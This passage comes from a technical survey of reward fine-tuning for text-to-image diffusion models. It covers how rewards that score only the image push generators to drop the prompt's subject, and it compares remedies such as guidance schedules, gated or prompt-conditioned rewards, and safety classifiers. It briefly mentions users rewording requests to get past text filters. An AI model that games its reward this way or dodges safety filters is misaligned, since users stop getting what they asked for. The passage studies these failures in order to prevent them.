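Early stopping has a similar limitation, since an image-only reward keeps rising as the subject disappears and so can't be used to decide when to stop. The developer needs a separate measure of prompt alignment and has to check it often, because the share of off-prompt pictures can grow quickly once they stop being rare. Liang and colleagues still recommend early stopping as a practical safeguard because they found that even their preferred remedy, training on several rewards at once, only delays reward hacking.

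### Leaving the early steps to the original model

KL penalties and LoRA scaling restrain the model throughout sampling, but the subject is mostly determined in the early steps. Jena and colleagues explain this with a model that can produce only a fixed set of images. If two of these images are a distance d apart, their noisy versions xₜ are centred αₜ · d apart, with noise of width σₜ. Even an ideal observer could identify the underlying image only 69% of the time when αₜ · d equals σₜ, and 99.9% of the time when αₜ · d is six times σₜ.

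Early in sampling, the noise is much larger than the difference between a cat and a toad, and a small push from the network can send the picture towards either one. Once the noise is small compared with that difference, the picture is clearly one or the other, and the remaining steps mostly add detail. It should therefore be much easier for a reward that acts only in those later steps to restyle a toad than to replace it.

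Jena and colleagues put this into practice with Annealed Importance Guidance (AIG). Like Jin and colleagues' method, AIG mixes the two models' predictions, but it raises the tuned model's share, λ, from 0 at the start of sampling to 1 at the end. The original model therefore determines the subject and composition, and the tuned model finishes the image.

The tests of AIG used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL, each trained with DRaFT on either PickScore or HPSv2. CLIP scores for text match were consistently lower for the tuned models than for the originals, even though both rewards take the prompt as input. AIG had higher CLIP scores than LoRA scaling for all four models overall, but not on prompts for photographs, where the tuned models tended to make cartoon-like images and AIG kept more of that style. In a study with 36 people and more than 1,500 votes, participants preferred AIG to plain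 DRaFT on variety and quality, with no loss of text match.

AIG assumes that a high-scoring image is close to what the original model has begun to draw. Jena and colleagues note that this is usually true for changes of style but may not be for counts and spatial relations, so AIG does little to correct a model's mistakes. This limitation would be useful with an image-only reward, because the tuned model should also find it harder to swap the toad for a cat.

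In *ImageReFL*, Sorokin, Nakhodnov and colleagues (2025) switch abruptly rather than gradually, with the original model running the first steps and the tuned model running the rest. When they tuned the model with standard ReFL, this worked well only if the tuned model ran at least half the steps. They therefore designed a training method, also called ImageReFL, for a model that takes over late. It adds noise to a real captioned image, has the model denoise it, and rewards the result. To keep the model stable, they also use the ordinary denoising loss and run standard ReFL on every fourth training step. The tuned model then needed to run only the last 10 of 40 steps on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and only the last 5 on SDXL.

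| CLIPScore after tuning | ReFL | ReFL with AIG | Original model, then ReFL | ImageReFL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, HPSv2.1 reward | 29.81 | 29.56 | 30.10 | 30.37 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, PickScore reward | 28.98 | 29.05 | 29.56 | 30.39 |
| SDXL, HPSv2.1 reward | 31.96 | 31.86 | 33.69 | 33.59 |
| SDXL, PickScore reward | 31.17 | 31.71 | 33.15 | 33.34 |

Switching models improved text match in every case, by up to two points on SDXL. When twenty people compared ImageReFL with plain ReFL, they chose ImageReFL for its match to the text 52% and 56% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and 71% and 61% on SDXL.

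Classifier-free guidance may account for part of the improvement. Sorokin and colleagues used it with the original model but not with the tuned one, so the switched images had guidance in the early steps, when the subject takes shape, and the plain ReFL images had none. The table also leaves out the untuned models, so it doesn't show whether switching recovered all the text match that ReFL had lost. The reasoning about early steps applies at least as well to an image-only reward, but these experiments don't test that because all of their rewards use the prompt.

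### Drift without any training

Best-of-N selection can raise an image-only score without changing the generator. It makes N images for a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose, as in the original example, that 1% of the pictures for "toad" show a cat and that cats outscore toads. Selection then keeps a cat whenever at least one of the N pictures shows one. The chance of that is 1 − 0.99ᴺ, which is about 10% for N = 10 and 63% for N = 100.

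This large change costs little in KL divergence. Let u be the share of the reference model's pictures that score below a given picture. For a random picture, u is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. For the best of N, its probability density is N · uᴺ⁻¹, and averaging the logarithm of that density gives

KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

For N = 100 this is 3.6 nats. Ties between scores lower the figure, to 2.3 nats when only two pictures are possible. Reward fine-tuning would produce the same share of cats at β = 0.39. Most requests for a toad would then produce a cat, even though a developer who saw a divergence of two or three nats might think the model had barely changed.

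Selection can only return pictures the generator already makes, so guidance protects well against selecting one that ignores the prompt. Under the formal target at w = 5, the best of 100 pictures would be a cat about once in 95 million requests. Guidance protects much less well against mistakes the generator often makes even with guidance, such as wrong counts and positions.

*MIRA* (Zhai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested selection and a stronger method, Direct Noise Optimization (DNO), on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with the aesthetic score as the reward and the names of the 45 animals as prompts. DNO makes an image, calculates how changing the random noise used in sampling would raise the score, changes the noise accordingly and repeats, here 50 times. The network's weights stay fixed, but DNO can reach images that random sampling would almost never produce.

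DNO restricts the noise to keep it statistically plausible. Zhai and colleagues argue that this isn't enough because a tiny change in the noise can produce a very different image. Their method, MIRA, instead adds an approximate KL penalty on the images, comparing those generated from the adjusted noise with those from the original noise.

| Method | Changes the weights? | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore |
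| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIRA | No | 5.65 | 25.96 |
| Best of 50 | No | 6.04 | 24.07 |
| DNO | No | 9.04 | 22.96 |
| Diffusion-DPO | Yes | 5.93 | 25.34 |
| D3PO | Yes | 6.03 | 23.30 |

DNO raised the unmodified generator's aesthetic score of 5.37 by 3.7 points, almost as much as DDPO gained in *PRDP*'s experiment, but it had the lowest CLIPScore in the table. Given a prompt for a fly, it produced a high-scoring image with no fly in it. DNO scored 0.281 and MIRA 0.063 on a measure of how far a set of images has drifted from the original model's output. Participants in a 100-person study preferred MIRA's images to DNO's 80% of the time.

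MIRA's gain in reward was also much smaller, at 0.28 points, less than half the gain from choosing the best of 50. Zhai and colleagues found the same trade-off within MIRA when they used image darkness as the reward. A larger β raised the CLIPScore but made darker images harder to get. MIRA's advantage over DNO may therefore come largely from optimising less, and the comparison can't show that MIRA would follow the prompt better at the same aesthetic score. The table also lacks a CLIPScore for the unmodified generator, so it's unknown how much each method lowered the score.

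The fly missing from DNO's image is still strong evidence that optimizing a score computed without the prompt is enough to cause this failure. DNO changed no weights, so damage to the network can't explain the missing fly, and the same generator would have drawn one from ordinary noise.

Training can still make the outcome better or worse than selection does. Diffusion-DPO and D3PO both fine-tune the generator on pairs of images in which one is preferred, and both reached aesthetic scores close to those from selecting the best of 50 images. Diffusion-DPO's CLIPScore was 1.3 points higher than selection's, and D3PO's was 0.8 points lower. The harm from training is also harder to undo, because the user needs the old weights to get the original generator back, whereas someone selecting images by aesthetic score can simply stop.

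## Do safety and image-quality classifiers act like aesthetic scores?

Aesthetic scores and safety checks both depend only on the picture, but they can have very different effects on how closely a generator follows the prompt. An aesthetic score ranks acceptable pictures against one another, so the generator can always gain by making a more attractive one. A safety check can give every harmless picture the same score, which leaves nothing to gain from changing a picture that is already harmless.

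### A score that only passes or fails

Suppose r(x) is 1 if a safety classifier passes the picture and 0 if it flags it. The KL-regularised optimum multiplies the probability of every passing picture by the same factor, exp(1/β), so passing pictures keep their relative probabilities. If a share s of the reference model's pictures for a prompt pass, the share after tuning is

s · exp(1/β) / [ s · exp(1/β) + 1 − s ]

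This approaches 1 as β approaches zero, and the optimum becomes

p*(x|c) = p_ref(x|c) / s for pictures that pass, and 0 for the rest

The limit is p_ref(x | c, safe), the reference model with its flagged pictures removed. This distribution still depends on the prompt c, whereas under an aesthetic score the limit is the same top-scoring picture for every prompt that could produce it.

For a prompt like "a toad on a lily pad", perhaps 98% of the reference model's pictures pass the classifier. Tuning makes each of those pictures 2% more likely, which moves the model only 0.02 nats from the reference. If 97% of the reference model's pictures both passed and matched the prompt, 99% of the tuned model's pictures match it.

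Suppose the reference model draws 1,000 pictures for a prompt about a gory battle, and a safety classifier passes only 3% of them. Of those 30 pictures, 10 show a battle without gore, 15 show something else, and 5 are gory ones that the classifier missed. Tuning makes each passing picture about 33 times as likely and moves the model 3.5 nats from the reference model. Afterward, a third of the pictures show a bloodless battle, half show something else, and a sixth are still gory, because tuning amplifies the classifier's mistakes along with the safe pictures.

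Group-relative training also produces no update from most groups of pictures for harmless prompts. If all 24 pictures in a group pass, their scores all equal the group's mean, so every picture has zero advantage. At a 98% pass rate, this happens in 62% of groups. For the gory battle, 48% of groups contain no passing picture, and those groups produce no update either.

These results depend on the KL penalty, as they do whenever outputs tie for the top score. Without the penalty, drawing the same harmless landscape for every prompt is also optimal. Adding harmless prompts to the training set doesn't solve this by itself, because the landscape gets the top score on those prompts too. But when there is a KL penalty, adding them extends it to those prompts, which limits the damage that spreads to them through the shared weights.

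### A score that ranks harmless pictures

Many safety rewards use the classifier's estimated probability instead of a pass-or-fail result. The classifier might rate one harmless picture 0.1% likely to be unsafe and another 3% likely. The table gives the factor by which each form of reward multiplies the odds of the first picture over the second.

| Reward | Gap between the pictures | Factor at β = 0.25 | Factor at β = 0.01 |
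| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pass or fail, with a threshold of 50% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Probability that the picture is safe | 0.029 | 1.12 | 18 |
| Log-odds that the picture is safe | 3.43 | about 900,000 | about 10¹⁴⁹ |

When the reward is the classifier's probability, harmless pictures get similar scores because no score can exceed 1. At a moderate β, this reward behaves much like pass or fail. At a very low β, it behaves like an aesthetic score and favours whichever picture the classifier scores as safest. Log-odds have no upper limit, so a reward based on them does this even at a moderate β.

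Dividing by the group's standard deviation removes much of the protection that probabilities offer, because it magnifies small differences between scores. Even if all 24 pictures for a harmless prompt score between 0.97 and 0.999, the model still learns to make them look less like pictures the classifier rates unsafe, perhaps by leaving out people.

In an experiment similar to the cat and toad example, Clark and colleagues gave the generator prompts such as "bear", "dog" and "mouse", but rewarded it with the logarithm of an image classifier's probability for "cat". This reward approaches its maximum of zero as the probability approaches one. The animals acquired cat-like textures but mostly kept their original shapes, and Clark and colleagues concluded that the classifier relies on texture. The result also suggests that a graded reward may do limited damage to the subject if a change short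 of replacing it is enough to bring the score near its maximum.

### The swimsuit test

Clark and colleagues also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 with a classifier for NSFW ("not safe for work") content. Before fine-tuning, the prompt "swimsuit" mostly produced people wearing swimsuits, and afterwards it produced empty swimsuits laid flat. The researchers describe this as a useful way to handle ambiguous prompts, but give no figures.

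Both kinds of picture match the prompt, so the change doesn't reduce prompt alignment. It resembles the restricted distribution, in which the model keeps the safer of two readings it already produced. But the same change would be a failure if the user had asked for "a swimmer in a swimsuit".

The size of the change may also depend on whether the reward is pass-or-fail or graded. Suppose the reference model draws people 90% of the time and flat swimsuits the rest, and a pass-or-fail classifier accepts half of the pictures with people and all of the flat swimsuits. After tuning, 82% of the pictures would still show people. For flat swimsuits to become the majority, the classifier would have to flag about nine in ten of the pictures with people. A graded score could produce the same change even if it rated most of those pictures as safe, because it could rate flat swimsuits as safer still. Clark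 and colleagues' score was probably graded, since their method differentiates the reward and a hard threshold has a gradient of zero almost everywhere.

A related experiment used the prompt "a farmer market" and penalised the model whenever an object detector found people in its pictures. Most of the original pictures had people in the background. After tuning, every picture showed only vegetables. The prompt didn't mention people, but someone who wanted a busy market would be disappointed.

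### When overriding the prompt is the purpose

Lamba and colleagues write that a safely aligned model should refuse or alter prompts that seek disallowed content. For those prompts, a fall in prompt alignment is the intended result. Some methods deliberately remove the text signal, but only for chosen prompts. According to *SafeText* (2025), Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) trains the model so that its noise prediction for unsafe prompts matches its prediction without a prompt.

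Limits on what safety training changes can fail. *SafeText*, which makes a generator safer by tuning its text encoder, found that applying ESD's training loss to that encoder also worsened the pictures for safe prompts.

There is good reason to leave the prompt out of a safety score, because a user can reword a request to get past a text filter, but the wording can't change the score of a finished picture. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (Kumar, Deria and colleagues, 2026) also points out that maximising a reward for matching the prompt can, on unsafe prompts, train the model to make the unsafe pictures that users request.

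An image-only score can't make exceptions based on the request. If it flags nudity, it flags an anatomical drawing made for a medical student as readily as similar-looking pornography. Whether changing the student's drawing goes too far depends on the developer's policy, which the classifier may represent badly.

For clearly harmless prompts, a developer can compare the tuned model with the restricted distribution, which removes only the few flagged pictures. The safety rule requires no other change. The developer can look for other changes by having a judge match pictures to these prompts before and after tuning.

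### Safety tuning and harmless prompts

Vysotskyi, Kohut and colleagues (2026), in *Critic-Guided Reinforcement Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion*, used a graded, image-only safety reward. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on

r(x) = 1 − p_nsfw(x)

where p_nsfw is a public detector's probability that the picture is unsafe. For training prompts, a vision-language model captioned pictures from an NSFW-detection dataset. A second network, the critic, predicts the final reward from partly denoised pictures, which makes training steadier without changing the goal. They report that their method preserved fidelity to harmless prompts across the concepts they removed. This is encouraging, and it fits the small gaps that a probability leaves between harmless pictures, but it doesn't show what longer training or a higher weight on the reward would do.

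Han and Lee (2026), in *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small controller without changing the generator's weights. At regular intervals during sampling, the controller sets how strongly to subtract the part of the text signal that points towards unsafe content. Its reward at each step depends on an estimate of how unsafe the picture is becoming, with penalties for intervening and for leaving the original sampling path. A final reward combines the LAION aesthetic score, a penalty for unsafe content and CLIP's score for how well the picture matches the prompt.

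Without the final reward, the CLIP score on Stable Diffusion 1.5 fell from 0.31 to 0.27, while the share of unsafe pictures for non-adversarial prompts rose only from 19% to 22%. Apart from its two penalties, the remaining reward depended only on the image, so staying close to the original path didn't fully preserve prompt alignment. However, this comparison removed all three parts of the final reward at once. Half of the test prompts were unsafe, and if the CLIP score included them, some of the fall may have been intended.

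Kumar and colleagues avoided the problem on harmless prompts by using a reward that reads the prompt. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 with group-relative training and a KL penalty, using embeddings from HPSv2. The reward is the similarity between the picture's embedding and this target:

target = z(c), or z(c) + 0.5 · v rescaled to unit length if the prompt is unsafe

Here z(c) is the prompt's embedding, and v points from the average embedding of unsafe phrases to that of safe ones. A prompt counts as unsafe if its embedding points away from v. The model is therefore rewarded for following harmless prompts and for drawing safer versions of unsafe ones.

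On prompts that tend to elicit unsafe pictures, the number of exposed body parts that a nudity detector found fell from 646 to 31. The effects on harmless prompts were mixed:

- The GenEval score rose from 42.1% to 47.8%. Training included more than 7,100 prompts similar to GenEval's, so much of the gain probably came from practice. A model trained only on nudity prompts scored 44.1%.
- Accuracy on prompts for two objects rose from 40% to 61%, while accuracy on counting fell slightly, from 32% to 30%.
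- CLIP's match between pictures and everyday captions barely changed, from 0.313 to 0.311.
- FID, which measures how far a set of generated pictures differs statistically from real ones, worsened from 37.4 to 52.3. Kumar and colleagues attribute this mainly to training on generated pictures.

The model's pictures changed considerably, but it followed harmless prompts about as well as before or better.

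Another of their rewards, the negative of CLIP's match between the picture and an unsafe prompt, caused a collapse. They used it only with unsafe prompts, and the model learned to make structureless pictures that matched no prompt, safe or unsafe. This shows the danger of a penalty that doesn't level off, since a picture that is already harmless still scores higher if it matches the prompt even less. It isn't direct evidence about image-only scores, because this reward uses the prompt.

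Other ways of making generators safer can also reduce prompt adherence on harmless prompts. *PromptSafe* (2025) compared nine systems, including unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4, and reported CLIP scores from 24.64 to 26.56 on everyday captions. *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) found that stronger settings of text-dependent safety methods lowered CLIP scores on both harmless and unsafe captions. Most of these methods don't use reward fine-tuning, so the losses need a different explanation. *SPQR* (2025), a benchmark for safety-tuned generators, argues that evaluations should measure prompt adherence and visual quality alongside safety.

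None of these studies trained a generator on a pass-or-fail, image-only safety score and then measured how well it followed harmless prompts. The prediction that such a score would do little harm therefore rests on the mathematics.

### Image-quality scores

MANIQA and DeQA are no-reference quality scores that estimate a picture's technical quality without comparing it with an original. They respond to flaws such as blur, noise and compression damage. DeQA computes its score from the probabilities that a multimodal language model assigns to particular answer words.

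Both give graded scores, so they behave more like aesthetic scores than pass-or-fail checks. They should do less harm to the subject, because a picture of a toad can be as sharp as one of a cat. The prompts most at risk ask for something the scorer treats as a flaw, such as motion blur, film grain or a rough pencil sketch. Suppose the reference model makes a blurry picture 80% of the time when asked for "a blurry photo of a toad", and sharp pictures score 0.3 points higher. At any β below about 0.22, most of the pictures will be sharp. They will still show toads, so a test that checks only the subject would miss the change.

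These scores can also miss obvious flaws. Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of generated pictures, each with one clean picture and one containing a visible artefact. They describe generated pictures with artefacts such as bent tennis rackets and duplicated limbs. They recorded how often each scorer scored the clean picture higher, counting a tie as half.

| Scorer | Uses the prompt? | Right | Tied | Wrong | Accuracy |
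| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MANIQA | No | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 |
| LAION aesthetic score | No | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| DeQA | No | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
| HPS | Yes | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| ORM, a model that judges prompt match | Yes | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| Grounding DINO, an object detector | Yes | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| UnifiedReward | Yes | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | Yes | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
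| ArtifactReward | No | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

Guessing would score 0.50 on the 202 pairs, with a standard error of about 0.035. DeQA did no better than chance, while MANIQA and the aesthetic score did worse. This may be because a picture with an extra arm can still be sharp and colourful. Hong and colleagues selected the pairs by hand, so the figures may not apply to generated pictures in general.

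The graded scores (MANIQA, DeQA and the aesthetic score) never tied, so each would have pushed training towards one picture in every pair, often the flawed one. Grounding DINO, whose score saturates, tied on 143 pairs, where it would have neither discouraged nor rewarded those artefacts.

ArtifactReward, Hong and colleagues' own scorer, is also image-only. Its score is the probability that a vision-language model answers "no", relative to "yes", when asked whether the picture contains unrealistic artefacts. In the four example pairs they show, the clean pictures scored from 0.75 to 0.91 and the flawed ones from 0.27 to 0.48. Used directly, the score would still reward some clean pictures more than others. A threshold of 0.5 would separate the clean pictures from the flawed ones in all eight examples and give the clean ones equal rewards.

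A threshold doesn't help when the prompt asks for the flaw that the classifier detects. If a pass-or-fail quality check flags blur, nearly every good answer to "a blurry photo of a toad" fails. The distribution restricted to passing images then consists mostly of sharp pictures, which the user didn't want.

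## How can the prompt be put back into the reward?

A quality check that took the prompt as an input could pass a blurry toad when the user had asked for one. Replacing r(x) with a prompt-conditioned reward r(x, c) is the natural remedy for text-conditioning erosion, but it works only if the reward meets three conditions:

1. The highest-scoring picture differs from one prompt to the next.
2. The score drops when a picture misses what its prompt asked for.
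3. The drop is larger than anything the generator could gain with a more attractive picture.

A reward formula can include the prompt and still give the same picture the highest score for every prompt. In r(x, c) = r(x) + b(c), for example, the bonus b(c) is the same for every picture scored under a given prompt, so it doesn't change their ranking.

Scorers detect some kinds of mismatch better than others. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models*, had people judge whether 27,500 pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1 matched their prompts. They measured how often each scorer rated a matching picture above a non-matching one for the same prompt, where guessing would give 50%. For pairs of objects, such as "a cat and a dog", CLIP was right 72% of the time and PickScore 79%. For counts, such as "three deer", PickScore was right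 73% of the time but CLIP only 60%, so training a generator on CLIP's score would do little to teach it to get counts right.

The last condition is about size, and the cat and toad example shows what it requires. Suppose the developer adds a match term of size λ to the aesthetic score:

r(x, c) = r(x) + λ · m(x, c)

Here m is 1 if the picture shows the requested animal and 0 if it doesn't. For the prompt "toad", the toad picture gets a reward of 5 + λ and the cat picture gets 7. Without a KL penalty, the model that maximizes reward always draws cats for this prompt if λ is below 2 and toads if λ is above 2.

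The developer could instead multiply the two scores, r(x) · m(x, c), so that an image with a match score of zero gets no reward. The toad image then gets a reward of 5, and the cat image gets 0.

| Reward under "toad" | Toad earns | Cat earns | Cats at β = 0.25 | Cats without a penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aesthetic score alone | 5 | 7 | 97% | 100% |
| Match term, λ = 1 | 6 | 7 | 36% | 100% |
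| Match term, λ = 1.9 | 6.9 | 7 | 1.5% | 100% |
| Match term, λ = 2.1 | 7.1 | 7 | 0.7% | 0% |
| Match term, λ = 3 | 8 | 7 | 0.02% | 0% |
| Gate | 5 | 0 | Fewer than one in a billion | 0% |

With the penalty, the log-odds of a cat are −4.6 + (2 − λ)/β. With a match term of λ = 1.9, cats are rare at β = 0.25, but they still score 0.1 higher, so they become the majority once β falls below 0.022. When λ is above 2, weakening the penalty makes cats rarer.

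In a real generator, λ has to exceed the largest gap in score, across all prompts, between the best picture overall and the best picture that fits the prompt. Nobody knows that gap before training, because training finds pictures that no one has scored. A gate doesn't require an estimate of it, because a picture of a cat gets no reward for the prompt "toad", however beautiful it is.

Gates also have weaknesses. A picture that matches the prompt must always get a higher reward than one that fails, but if quality scores can be negative, as ImageReward's can, multiplication gives an unattractive match less than the zero a failing picture gets. Also, as with a pass-or-fail safety score, a group in which every picture fails produces no update. Adding the scores instead would produce one, but only towards more attractive pictures that still fail.

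### Rewards that score only the match

If the reward has no quality term, an attractive picture can't make up for a mismatch with the prompt. Black and colleagues built such a reward from two existing models. LLaVA, an open vision-language model, generates a description of the image when given the question "what is happening in this image?" BERTScore, a text metric, then compares the description with the prompt. They used its recall version, which roughly finds the closest word in the description for each word in the prompt and averages the similarities. If the prompt is "a dolphin riding a bike", a description with no bike scores lower, but extra details don't lower the score.

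The training prompts combined 45 animals with three activities: riding a bike, playing chess and washing dishes. The improvement in prompt alignment carried over to new animals and to new activities such as taking an exam. The weak point is that a colour or a count can't affect the reward if LLaVA leaves it out of its description.

Kim and colleagues start instead from a score that mixes match with attractiveness and take the attractiveness out. Their method, TextNorm, scores the same picture against the real prompt c and a set of contrasting prompts c′:

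r_norm(x, c) = exp(r(x, c)/τ) / [ exp(r(x, c)/τ) + Σ exp(r(x, c′)/τ) ]

For "two dogs", the contrasting prompts might be "three dogs" and "two cats". τ controls how much a difference in score matters. If the original score is the sum of an attractiveness part and a match part, the attractiveness part multiplies every term by the same factor and cancels.

The sum with λ = 1 failed in the table, but adding "cat" as the contrasting prompt, with τ = 0.5, gives the toad picture a reward of 0.88 under "toad" and the cat picture 0.12. The aesthetic scores of 5 and 7 no longer matter, and any positive λ ranks the toad picture first.

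The effect of normalising depends heavily on the choice of contrasting prompts. Across the whole benchmark, PickScore alone ranked a matching picture above a non-matching one 76% of the time. Normalising against random prompts lowered this to 64%, presumably because comparison with an unrelated prompt doesn't show whether a picture has two dogs or three. Contrasting prompts written by a language model raised the figure to 78%. Combining PickScore with ImageReward helped more than the contrasting prompts did, raising it to 82%.

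Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 30 prompts and asked people to compare the results with those of the original model and of models tuned on ImageReward or PickScore. When they fine-tuned on the highest-scoring pictures, TextNorm won about twice as many comparisons on prompt alignment as it lost, with similar image quality. When they used DDPO, alignment improved even more but image quality fell. They suspect this was because the people who provided the labels for tuning TextNorm had mainly considered alignment. A simpler explanation is that normalising cancels much of the reward for attractive pictures, so little in the reward stops a strong optimiser from degrading image quality.

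### Scoring one picture under two altered prompts

*Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* also subtracts one score from another, but for a different purpose. Its method, Semantic Relative Preference Optimization (SRPO), uses reward models that multiply an embedding of the picture, f(x), by an embedding of the text. It adds words for a desired quality, such as realism, to one copy of the prompt and words for an unwanted quality to another. The reward is the difference between the two scores:

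r(x, c) = f(x) · (C₁ − C₂)

C₁ and C₂ are the embeddings of the two altered prompts. The subtraction cancels biases that don't depend on the text, such as the preference for reddish tones that the paper reports in HPSv2.

However, both copies contain the user's prompt, so the subtraction also cancels much of the prompt's contribution. If the added words shifted every prompt's embedding by the same amount, C₁ − C₂ would be identical for all prompts and the reward would depend only on the image. Real embeddings are less regular, but a reward can take the prompt as an input and still depend on it very little. The paper also offers a version that replaces C₁ − C₂ with k · C₁ + (1 − k) · C₂. Those weights add to 1, so the prompt's full contribution remains.

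The results fit this reading. After SRPO training with HPSv2.1, human raters rated 39% of FLUX.1's pictures excellent for realism, up from 8%, while the GenEval score for prompt-following slipped from 0.678 to 0.665. The same training algorithm with the ordinary HPSv2.1 score reached 0.668, so the relative score improved realism without preserving prompt-following any better. With *DanceGRPO*'s method and the same reward model, the GenEval score fell to 0.585. That method used 480 GPU-hours, compared with about 5 for SRPO, so the amount of training may explain much of the difference.

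The paper's workaround for image-only scorers is to compare each picture's score with that of a slightly noisy copy. This doesn't put the prompt back into the reward, because both scores, and therefore their difference, depend only on the picture.

### Weighted sums in practice

Developers usually want pictures to be attractive as well as accurate, so most of them add several rewards together. Clark and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the sum of 10 times PickScore, 2 times HPSv2 and 0.05 times the aesthetic score. The original model drew "a raccoon washing dishes" correctly less than half the time, while the tuned model almost always got it right. Clark and colleagues attribute such improvements to PickScore and HPSv2, which measure the similarity between the prompt and the picture.

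They tried a few settings and chose the weights by looking at sample pictures. The weights differ so much partly because the three rewards produce gradients of very different sizes. *PRDP* later used the same weights in its large-scale training.

*PRDP* also reports all three scores for the models it trained on the aesthetic score alone, so we can check how well these weights guard against collapse. The table below applies the weights to those models' average scores.

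| Model | 10 × PickScore | 2 × HPSv2 | 0.05 × aesthetic | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 2.155 | 0.567 | 0.275 | 2.997 |
| DDPO (ignores the prompt) | 1.989 | 0.526 | 0.476 | 2.991 |
| PRDP, β = 0.1 (ignores the prompt) | 2.038 | 0.529 | 0.485 | 3.052 |
| PRDP, β = 1 | 2.199 | 0.559 | 0.431 | 3.189 |
| PRDP, β = 10 | 2.212 | 0.568 | 0.373 | 3.153 |

Training responds to changes in the scores, so PickScore's 72% share of the original model's total doesn't show that the prompt is well protected. When the DDPO model stopped following the prompt, it lost 0.207 on PickScore and HPSv2 together and gained 0.202 on aesthetics. Raising the aesthetic weight from 0.05 to 0.052 would have put it ahead of the original model. The PRDP model at β = 0.1, which also ignored its prompts, is already ahead by 0.056.

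With these weights, one collapsed model has a slightly lower total than the starting model, and the other has a higher one. The stronger protection against collapse is that the models at β = 1 and β = 10 have higher totals than both collapsed models, so an optimiser that can reach them would get less reward by collapsing. A model that ignores the prompt would have the highest total of the five only if the aesthetic weight exceeded about 0.18. However, none of the five was trained on the combined reward, and training on it might produce off-prompt pictures with higher totals than these.

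*PRDP* reports that training on the combined reward raised the total on five sets of unseen prompts, by amounts ranging from 0.23 for photographs to 0.39 for paintings. The largest aesthetic gain in the table above would add only 0.21 to the total, so PickScore and HPSv2 probably rose as well. Both also give attractive pictures higher scores, so the totals can't show how much of the gain came from following the prompt.

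### Putting alignment first

Developers of recent generators tend to train a separate scorer for each goal. *WeLM-Image* (2026) describes four scorers, one each for image-text alignment, aesthetics, rendered text and naturalness. Its alignment scorer uses criteria that include counts, spatial relations, negation and style.

In *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe a layered reward design for the Qwen team's image generator. They argue that a stunning picture has failed if it ignores the requested content, so they start with an alignment reward, then add rewards for aesthetics and portraits. The alignment scorer checks the presence and number of objects before their attributes, positions and actions. A picture that fails the most important checks gets a low score whatever its other qualities.

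That cap applies only within the alignment score. The training program combines the rewards as a weighted sum:

advantage = Σ wₖ · (Rₖ − μₖ) / σₖ

Rₖ is the picture's score on reward k, μₖ and σₖ are the mean and standard deviation of that score across pictures for the same prompt, and the weights wₖ sum to 1. A beautiful picture that doesn't match the prompt therefore keeps its full aesthetic credit.

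Normalising each reward separately makes the weights easier to choose. A lone cat among 24 pictures for "toad" has an aesthetic advantage of +4.8 and an alignment advantage of −4.8, so with equal weights the two cancel. Alignment then needs only more weight than aesthetics, whereas before λ had to exceed an unknown gap. If the cat also beats the other pictures on a third reward, alignment needs more than half the total weight. The Qwen team gives the portrait reward a higher weight on portrait prompts, so alignment probably has the least margin there.

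Reinforcement learning followed by distillation raised the model's alignment score on the team's own benchmark from 57.6 to 59.3, and its aesthetic score from 57.1 to 58.7. Its rating in blind user comparisons rose by 78 points. Alignment and aesthetics can therefore improve together under a weighted sum. Xu, Gao and colleagues don't report a run without the alignment reward, so how much it contributed is unclear.

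They also compared ways of using classifier-free guidance. Using it in both sampling and the training objective made the pictures collapse. Without guidance in either, the reward scores rose steadily, but the model gradually lost the ability to draw particular styles and well-known people. The alignment reward didn't prevent this, which suggests it covered less of the prompt than guidance did. Sampling with guidance but training without it worked best. Black and colleagues had found the same combination harmful in their simpler method, so the effect seems to depend on the rest of the training procedure.

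### Balancing rewards without weights

Parrot, a method from 2024, avoids choosing weights for the rewards. According to *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026), Parrot uses a second network to expand the prompt and trains on pictures that dominate others. One picture dominates another if it scores at least as well on every reward and better on at least one. The pictures that no other picture dominates form the Pareto front.

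Pareto selection doesn't meet the size condition. Under "toad", the cat has the higher aesthetic score and the toad has the better match, so neither dominates the other and both are on the front. If one picture has the highest aesthetic score in a batch, nothing can dominate it, however badly it misses the prompt. Pareto selection can rule out pictures that are worse in every respect, but it doesn't weigh a mismatch more heavily than a gain in beauty.

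*POCA* (2026), which trains generators to draw legible text, uses Pareto sorting to remove ambiguous training signals. If that means discarding comparisons in which neither picture dominates, training would no longer favour the cat over the toad, but it wouldn't favour the toad either.

### Gates in practice

Some reward designs fall between a sum and a gate. Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Sample Effective and Diverse Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation*, use one from an earlier system called Promptist. They train a language model to rewrite users' prompts and leave the image generator unchanged. The reward is the gain in aesthetic score plus

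min(20 · s − 5.6, 0)

where s is CLIP's similarity between the picture and the user's original prompt. Above 0.28 this term is zero, so a closer match earns nothing extra. Below 0.28, each drop of 0.01 costs as much as 0.2 aesthetic points. This is still a sum, and a large enough gain in beauty can pay for a mismatch. A similarity of 0.15 costs 2.6 points, less than the four points that DDPO gained in *PRDP*'s experiment.

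Shekhawat, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Aware Reward Scaling*, use a true gate, again to train a prompt rewriter for an unchanged Stable Diffusion 1.4. Their combined reward is

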